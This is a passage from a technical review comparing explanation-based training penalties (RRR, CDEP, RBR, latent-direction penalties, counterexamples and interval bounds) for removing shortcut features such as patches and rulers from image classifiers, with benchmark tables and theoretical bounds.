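| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5 | 63.0 ± 4.1 |
| Bounds on changes plus RRR | 83.3 | 70.9 ± 2.1 |
| Stronger RRR, random sampling | 87.3 | 78.2 ± 4.5 |
| Stronger RRR, directed search | 85.7 | 66.7 ± 1.9 |
| Stronger RRR, upper bound | 85.4 | 71.5 ± 9.2 |

Ordinary RRR raised worst-group accuracy by 11 points but lowered average accuracy by almost 10. The version with random sampling raised both. Its worst-group accuracy is the highest in any of these ISIC studies, but comparisons between them are unreliable because their architectures and data splits differ. Ghitu and colleagues did not test CDEP.

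To find out what RRR had done, Ghitu and colleagues calculated how far a network's input gradients can vary when the pixels in a region change. The unpenalized network scored 0.42 for the patch and 0.45 for the rest of the image, while the network trained with RRR scored 0.0017 and 0.002. The penalty reduced both values by a factor of more than 200, and the reduction was only slightly larger for the patch. They conclude that the RRR network was insensitive to both the patch and the lesion and learned poorly from any region.

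The near-equal reduction is good evidence that RRR failed to target the patch specifically, but "insensitive" is too strong. Dividing every logit by 200 would reduce the figures by the same factor without changing any classification. The measure also depends on how much the gradient varies, so a linear classifier would score zero however heavily it relied on the patch. The RRR network still responded to something in the images, because a network that gave every image the same answer would have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

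### Rulers and dark corners

A mask over the patches does not address other artifacts. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of malignancy by about 2.6. They explain that doctors often add a ruler to show the size of a lesion they have already judged to be cancerous, which means the ruler partly reveals the diagnosis. Heatmaps showed that the networks trained with and without CDEP had both learned to use the rulers.

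Nauta and colleagues found the same shortcut by accident. When their random inpainting covered ruler markings, the predicted probability of cancer dropped in a small number of images.

Friedrich and colleagues trained a network with RRR applied to the patches, and its heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs. They regard finding such unknown shortcuts as a benefit of working with explanations. They left ISIC out of their remaining tests because they could no longer assume that the patch was the only shortcut.

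Penalizing one artifact may increase reliance on another. A network that can no longer use the patch needs other evidence to fit the benign training images, and the absence of a ruler is weak evidence that a lesion is benign. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing earlier work in which models relied more on the remaining shortcuts after one was suppressed. None of these ISIC studies measured whether penalizing reliance on patches increased reliance on rulers.

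More masks would be the obvious remedy, but CDEP would then need either a further decomposition for each additional group or a single group that merges the ruler and the patch. Merging is risky because the two artifacts indicate opposite classes, so their contributions can cancel. This could happen only in benign images, since no malignant image has a patch, but benign images make up most of the data.

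### Penalizing a direction in latent space

Some artifacts, such as a tint from the camera or extra brightness from a clinic's lighting, affect the whole image and so have no outline to mask. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) penalizes reliance on such artifacts inside the network instead of at the pixels. The method needs only a label for each image indicating whether the artifact is present.

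The method starts with an already trained network. Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer for image $x$, and let $t$ be 1 if the image has the artifact and 0 if not. The direction that represents the artifact is

$$h=\sum_x\big(a(x)-\bar a\big)\big(t(x)-\bar t\,\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the labeled images. Up to a scaling factor, $h$ is the average activation with the artifact minus the average without it. The penalty then discourages the output $s$ from changing when the activations move along this direction:

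$$L_{\text{dir}}=\big(\nabla_a s\cdot h\big)^2.$$

This applies the gradient penalty to a single direction in a hidden layer. All layers up to that one must stay frozen, or training could change what the direction represents.

With several classes, adding the logits before taking the gradient would let their dependence on the artifact cancel. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each logit by a random sign $m_k$, either 1 or −1, for each training image. If $g_k$ is the derivative of logit $k$ along $h$, the products of different signs average out to zero, which leaves

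$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\sum_k m_k g_k\Big)^2\Big]=\sum_k g_k^2.$$

On average, the penalty covers every logit separately, although each image needs only one gradient. The original ISNet needed a heatmap for every class for the same coverage.

A more common approach trains a linear classifier to separate activations with and without the artifact, and uses its weights as the direction. In controlled tests, Dreyer and colleagues added an artifact to images and measured the resulting change in the activations. The cosine between the estimated direction and the average change was above 0.9 for the difference of averages and below 0.6 for the linear classifiers.

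Their ISIC experiment used a hidden message instead of the colored patches. They embedded the message in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values in training images of only one class, making a barely visible change across each image. They then fine-tuned each network for ten passes through the data and tested it on clean images and on images that all contained the message. Each cell gives accuracy on the clean images, then on the altered ones.

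| Fine-tuning | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76.2 / 34.9 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 84.2 / 62.9 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 76.7 / 42.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 83.1 / 68.7 |
| Artifact direction added to activations | 75.2 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 77.7 / 72.8 |
| Penalty on the direction | 74.3 / 57.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

Adding the artifact to every test image directly tests whether a network relies on it, just as pasting patches onto malignant lesions does. Penalizing the artifact's direction in a hidden layer gave the highest accuracy on altered images for all three networks, but VGG-16 still lost 17 points of accuracy when the artifact was present. The penalty also lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 6 points. Dreyer and colleagues expect some loss of this kind because such a direction can mix the artifact with useful features.

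RRR was at a disadvantage by design. The hidden message covers the whole image, so RRR's mask did too, and its penalty applied to the lesion as much as to the artifact. The penalty on the direction also increased the training time of VGG-16 by less, about 20% compared with 73% for RRR, because its extra backward pass stops at the chosen layer.

Dreyer and colleagues did not try this method on rulers, dark corners or colored patches. Rulers and dark corners would suit it, since noting that an image contains one is easier than outlining it. Testing it on colored patches would allow a direct comparison with CDEP on the same artifact.

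## Comparative tests on other datasets

Many of the results so far come from researchers comparing their own method with others. A benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues, a 2022 preprint published in 2023, is one of the few comparisons that cover two of the three families. It tests CDEP, RBR and the gradient penalty (RRR) under one protocol, along with three other methods. One is a version of RRR that penalizes Grad-CAM heatmaps. Another, HINT, rewards Grad-CAM relevance on the object instead of penalizing it elsewhere. The third adds counterexamples, copies of training images with random values in the masked region, and needs no explanation in the loss.

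### One protocol for six methods

Besides skin lesions, the benchmark used DecoyMNIST and DecoyFMNIST. DecoyFMNIST puts the same gray patches as DecoyMNIST on small pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Each result is an average over five runs of 50 epochs.

Friedrich and colleagues also introduced a "wrong reason" score. It sets negative attributions to zero, scales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and counts how much of the mask is above a threshold $\tau$, the average attribution over the test images:

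$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_d m_d\,\mathbb 1[a_d>\tau]}{\sum_d m_d}.$$

Here $a_d$ is the scaled attribution of pixel $d$, $m_d$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, and $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 100% means the whole patch stands out in the heatmap. Because the score discards negative values, it misses any patch that works by lowering a logit.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, then the wrong-reason scores on DecoyFMNIST under three explanation methods (lower is better).

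| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data without patches | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – | – |
| No penalty | 78.9 | 58.3 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 87.6 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
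| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

CDEP's 97.1% on DecoyMNIST almost equals the 97.2% that Rieger and colleagues reported, so a separate group has reproduced that result. The methods differed more on the clothing images, where CDEP recovered 18 of the 31 points of accuracy lost to the patches and RRR recovered all of them. CDEP did worse partly because its networks did not fit the training data as well. They reached only 89.8% on the training images, where the patch reveals the answer, compared with 98.7% for RRR.

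The wrong-reason scores favor methods that optimize the explanation used for scoring. RRR scores 0.0 on input gradients but 27.4 on LIME, and the Grad-CAM penalty has the lowest Grad-CAM score. CDEP has no such advantage, because none of the three scores uses contextual decomposition. Even so, its Grad-CAM score rises from 34.8 to 39.1, which is hard to read as success.

Counterexamples did about as well as the best penalties and took much less time. On DecoyMNIST, training for 50 epochs took 96 seconds without a penalty, 178 with counterexamples, 451 with CDEP, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR. CDEP was slightly faster than RRR here, although Rieger and colleagues had found it about 50% slower.

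### Incomplete and arbitrary masks

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with three kinds of faulty mask. An incomplete mask covered half the patch. An arbitrary mask covered a 5 × 3 pixel block in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the patch and the object. An empty mask covered nothing. The last two carry no information about the shortcut, so they should leave accuracy unchanged. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training without a penalty.

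| Data and mask | RRR | RBR | CDEP | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecoyMNIST, correct | +19.9 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +20.0 |
| DecoyMNIST, incomplete | +19.6 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +6.7 |
| DecoyMNIST, arbitrary | +3.3 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +0.3 |
| DecoyMNIST, empty | +1.0 | +1.5 | +3.5 | +0.2 |
| DecoyFMNIST, correct | +31.1 | +29.3 | +18.4 | +29.4 |
| DecoyFMNIST, incomplete | +24.2 | +16.0 | +16.8 | +3.4 |
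| DecoyFMNIST, arbitrary | +1.4 | −37.3 | +12.2 | −1.2 |
| DecoyFMNIST, empty | +1.3 | +1.4 | +6.0 | −0.4 |

Friedrich and colleagues say that incomplete masks work nearly as well as correct ones. This is true of the penalties on digits, but on clothing RBR lost almost half of its gain. Incomplete masks hurt the counterexample method most on both datasets, because the added images still contained half of the patch, which the network could use.

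On DecoyMNIST, CDEP gained 17.8 points from an arbitrary mask over an irrelevant block, almost as much as from the correct mask, and the runs varied by less than two points. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails this sanity check. They add that it improved accuracy even with empty masks, but those gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

They did not find the cause. One possibility is that, because convolutional filters apply the same weights everywhere in the image, a penalty on the response to a plain block at the edge also weakens the response to a plain gray patch in the corner. Whatever the cause, an improvement on DecoyMNIST alone does not show that CDEP acts on the region the user marked. Rieger and colleagues did not report a control with a misplaced mask.

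RBR had the opposite problem. With arbitrary masks on DecoyMNIST, its change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 40 points, which suggests that accuracy fell to chance in some runs but not in others.

RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the patch, while counterexamples needed considerably more. In another test, Friedrich and colleagues trained a network for 50 epochs without a penalty before switching one on. CDEP and RBR failed to restore test accuracy. The other methods restored it, although RRR's accuracy first dropped sharply.

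### What a penalty at the training points can guarantee

A correct mask may still not be enough, because most explanation penalties act only at the training examples. Suppose that a patch is absent from some training images ($x_2=0$) and present in others ($x_2=1$), and that the network's output depends on it as

$$f(x_2)=3x_2^2-2x_2^3.$$

The derivative is $6x_2(1-x_2)$, which is zero at both values. The gradient penalty is therefore zero on every training image, yet adding the patch moves the output from 0 to 1.

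Smoothness limits this. If the slope can change by at most $M$ per unit of $x_2$ and must be zero at both ends, it can rise to at most $M/2$ in the middle, so the output can change by at most $M/4$. The output of a nearly linear function, with $M$ close to zero, can therefore barely change with the patch.

Heo and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines for the Gaussian process mentioned earlier, a statistical model of smooth functions. The input has one legitimate feature $x_1$ and one shortcut $x_2$. The similarity between two inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ is

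$$k(x,\tilde x)=\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^2\frac{(x_i-\tilde x_i)^2}{2\theta_i^2}\Big),$$

where the length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far feature $i$ must move before the function can change much. Each $\theta_i^{-2}$ has the same gamma prior, whose mean is $a/b$, so a small $a/b$ means a very smooth function.

Differentiation is a linear operation, and a Gaussian process can take linear measurements of a function as data. Heo and colleagues therefore fit the labels together with extra observations that $\partial f/\partial x_2=0$ at every training point, which amounts to a perfectly satisfied gradient penalty. For the average fitted function, they derive

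$$f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\;\ge\;\frac{2\delta a}{b}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6+\delta x_1^2x_2^5\big),$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to". The change is at least proportional to the shift $\delta$ in the shortcut, and only a small $a/b$ can make it small. But both features share the prior, so this also smooths the function's dependence on $x_1$. Weight decay has the same drawback in a neural network.

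The bound is better read as a rate than as a guarantee for every dataset. If all the labels were zero, the fitted function would be zero everywhere, so the hidden constant must depend on the labels. The proof also assumes that $\delta$ is small compared with the distance to every training value of $x_2$, so it applies only in regions away from the data. Finally, the proof averages over the length scales while holding fixed a matrix that depends on them.

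For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Heo and colleagues derive a related upper limit on the change, which grows with the squared size of the weights. The change is therefore small when the weights are small, but it can also be small when they are large.

### How far the theorem carries over

Heo and colleagues suggest that the theorem may extend to any explanation that is linear in the function. LRP-0 qualifies in a ReLU network, since its relevance is $x_2\,\partial f/\partial x_2$. It also leaves an extra gap, because a pixel with value zero has zero relevance whatever its gradient. LRP-ε differs only slightly from LRP-0 for strongly active units, so the same concern applies. However, the ISNets kept their scores when the planted shapes changed, even though they were trained without weight decay, so the gap is not inevitable in practice.

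The RBR penalty is zero wherever the input gradient is zero, so RBR cannot rule out anything that a zero gradient leaves possible.

The theorem does not apply directly to contextual decomposition (CD), because CD scores depend on the network's internal weights and not only on the function they compute. In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, however, the CD score of the shortcut is $f(0,x_2)$, the output with everything else removed. A score of zero then means that the output is the same with no shortcut as with the shortcut at its actual value, whereas a gradient can miss a difference between the two. But this holds only when $x_1=0$, and real images always contain an object. If the function were nearly linear, the shortcut would have nearly the same effect with or without the object, so smoothing would help CDEP for a similar reason.

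### Training on changes to the masked region

Heo and colleagues' alternative does without an explanation. If a region is irrelevant, the network should classify the image correctly whatever that region contains:

$$L=\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+m\odot\xi),y\big).$$

The second term is the worst loss over all changes $\xi$ to the masked pixels, with no pixel changing by more than $\kappa$. The number $\alpha$ sets its weight. Finding the exact maximum is impractical in a deep network, so they tried three approximations:

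- Random noise in the masked region, averaged over several samples.
- A search for a harmful change, which takes seven steps in the direction that raises the loss.
- Interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest value each unit can take. The loss then combines the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logits of the others.

Intervals capture the effect of $x_2$ that the gradient penalty missed in the earlier example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+2x_2-1)$ at $x_1=0.5$ and $x_2=0$. If $x_2$ can range from −1 to 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −2.5 to 1.5 and its output from 0 to 1.5.

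A second theorem gives an upper bound on how much the output can change under this training. The bound is proportional to $a/b$, as before, but also to $C$, the greatest distance along the shortcut's axis from any input to one that the training handles well. More thorough training shrinks $C$, so the function can ignore the shortcut without becoming smoother overall.

The tests use two datasets. The first is the DecoyMNIST variant in which the decoy fills half the image and always indicates a wrong digit at test time. The second is the leaf photographs on which Shao and colleagues tested RBR. For the test, Heo and colleagues filled the background of these photographs with the average color of the training images. The table gives the average accuracy over classes and the accuracy on the worst class, over three runs.

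| Training | Decoy variant, average | Worst | Plants, average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 ± 1.3 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 ± 1.4 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 | 67.9 | 54.2 ± 24.7 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 ± 0.3 |
| Harmful changes | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 ± 0.3 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 ± 1.7 |
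| Harmful changes plus RRR | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 ± 2.8 |
| Interval bounds plus RRR | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 ± 0.3 |

CDEP did not improve worst-class accuracy over plain training on either dataset. On the plants, its results varied so much that three runs give little indication of its usual performance, but heatmaps of the CDEP networks mostly highlighted the background. On the decoys, CDEP clearly failed, with consistent results across runs.

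Harmful changes and interval bounds beat both penalties on the plants, while random noise had a lower worst-class accuracy than RRR. On the decoys, none of the three did better than RRR on average, and Heo and colleagues trace this to the size of the region. They analyze a linear model with $D$ irrelevant features that each equal the label and one relevant feature that equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. After training with random noise of variance 1 on the irrelevant features, the weights are

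$$w_{\text{relevant}}=\frac{K}{K+D},\qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}}=\frac{1}{K+D}\ \text{ each}.$$

With $K=10$, the relevant feature gets 91% of the total weight when there is one irrelevant feature and 9% when there are 100. The noise differs between features, so it averages out when the model sums many features, leaving the label.

This calculation covers only random noise. A harmful change could move all the features in the same direction, and then nothing would average out. Such a change is hard to find among so many pixels, and interval bounds become loose in large networks. RRR needs no search, since it reduces the gradient of each masked pixel directly. That helps explain why the combination reached 96.9% on the decoys although neither part alone exceeded 73%.

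In Heo and colleagues' measurements, training with interval bounds takes 2.2 times as long as training without a penalty. The figure is 2.3 for RRR, 4.9 for harmful changes and 7.0 for harmful changes plus RRR.

### Penalizing the worst gradient in the region

Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, combined the two ideas in 2025. Their stronger version of RRR, already described for skin lesions, penalizes the largest masked gradient. By the mean value theorem, if that gradient never exceeds $\delta^*$, a change of size $\varepsilon$ can move the output by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$. Their own bound adds a term that relies on the claim that bounding the gradient also bounds the curvature. This claim is not true in general, but the simpler bound does not depend on it.

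The three approximations mirror those for the loss. Random sampling keeps the largest value found among several altered images, the directed search moves step by step toward a larger value, and interval arithmetic through the forward and backward passes gives an upper bound. As printed, all three formulas measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training image, not how large it is. They would give a linear classifier no penalty however much it used the shortcut, so they probably omit a term that the software includes.

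Besides skin lesions with natural patches, the tests included the original DecoyMNIST, small skin images with a planted corner patch, and the plant dataset. In a text task, every positive training review began with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | Planted skin patch | Reviews | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
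| No penalty | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 52.5 ± 10.0 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 64.8 ± 20.6 |
| Interval bounds plus RRR | 88.1 | 70.1 | not tested | 76.0 ± 5.1 |
| Stronger RRR, random sampling | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 66.5 ± 29.2 |
| Stronger RRR, directed search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 79.2 ± 5.7 |
| Stronger RRR, upper bound | 94.7 | 78.1 | not tested | 82.3 ± 1.1 |

Ghitu and colleagues tested the upper bound on three of these datasets, and it gave the best result on each. They did not test it on the reviews, which they classified with BERT. The baselines included none of the three families, so these results do not show how CDEP, an LRP penalty or RBR would have ranked.

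Their study also supports the smoothing argument. They first varied the share of training images with masks while keeping weight decay at its tuned setting. On DecoyMNIST, the accuracy of RRR and most other methods hardly changed with the number of masks, but it fell quickly when weight decay moved away from that setting. Much of the apparent benefit of the masks may therefore have come from smoothing. The upper-bound version, by contrast, worked without weight decay and failed only when there were no masks.

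### Comparisons from 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues constrained only input gradients, so their 2026 benchmark does not rank the three families either. In their tests, improvements in the heatmaps carried over to other gradient-based explanations, but much less to LIME and other methods that alter the image and observe the prediction. The wrong-reason scores showed the same pattern. Combining several objectives did not reliably add their benefits together, whereas Heo and colleagues saw large gains from combining two.

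They also varied how often the shortcut matched the class in training, from 50% to 95% of images. The gains were clearest at the high end of this range and for shortcuts that a mask can separate from the object. When the shortcut was a tint over the whole image, training on masked images lost most of its advantage over the attribution penalties.

Medical imaging studies from 2026, such as *Learning from the Right Regions* and *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, build their losses on Grad-CAM. The concept-mask study by Elisha and colleagues is an exception for that year, since it compared a form of LRP with other explanations under the same loss.

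### Why the rankings disagree

Heo and colleagues attribute CDEP's poor results partly to the lack of a pretrained network. This could matter for photographs, but CDEP worked on the original DecoyMNIST in small networks without pretraining. The more likely cause on their variant is the size of the decoy, which covers half the image instead of one fiftieth. CDEP still helped on this variant when added to training on harmful changes, raising average accuracy from 67.6% to 84.8%.

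Tuning may also have hurt CDEP's results. Heo and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ up to 1,000, while Friedrich and colleagues settled on 1,000,000, the largest value in their search, so an even larger one might have worked better. The two programs may scale the loss differently, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. Heo and colleagues also tuned weight decay for RRR but not for CDEP, although their own theorem implies that this setting is crucial. For RBR on DecoyMNIST, Friedrich and colleagues used a $\lambda$ of 100,000 and Shao and colleagues used 0.001.

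The network architecture can also change how the methods rank. RBR did well in the four-layer network of the 2022 benchmark but often failed in deeper ones. The upper-bound version of the stronger RRR lost accuracy rapidly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, so its lead holds only for the architecture they had tuned.

Inaccurate masks can reverse the ranking of methods. On DecoyMNIST, counterexamples were slightly ahead of RRR and CDEP when the masks were correct, but more than ten points behind both when the masks covered only half of each patch. Ghitu and colleagues found that shrinking the masks did little harm to their method, while enlarging or shifting them did more, because the penalty then also suppressed useful features.

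Test scores also depend on how researchers remove a shortcut. On the plant dataset, Heo and colleagues' unpenalized network scored 71.3% when they filled the background with the average color but 55.8% when they added strong noise to it.

New methods tend to beat their baselines in the papers that introduce them. RRR reached 98.8% on DecoyMNIST in the 2022 benchmark by Friedrich and colleagues and 99.0% in the CDEP paper, but only 92.2% as a baseline for Ghitu and colleagues. Ghitu and colleagues used a fully connected network, which may explain part of the gap, although Ross and colleagues had brought a small network back to about 96% with the same penalty. Three of the four researchers who wrote the 2022 benchmark had helped to develop RBR. The team chose each $\lambda$ by test accuracy, which favours methods that are sensitive to it, and RBR came first on DecoyMNIST. But they also reported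 that RBR collapsed under arbitrary masks, had exploding gradients and took a long time to train, and these findings are more credible because they come from its developers.
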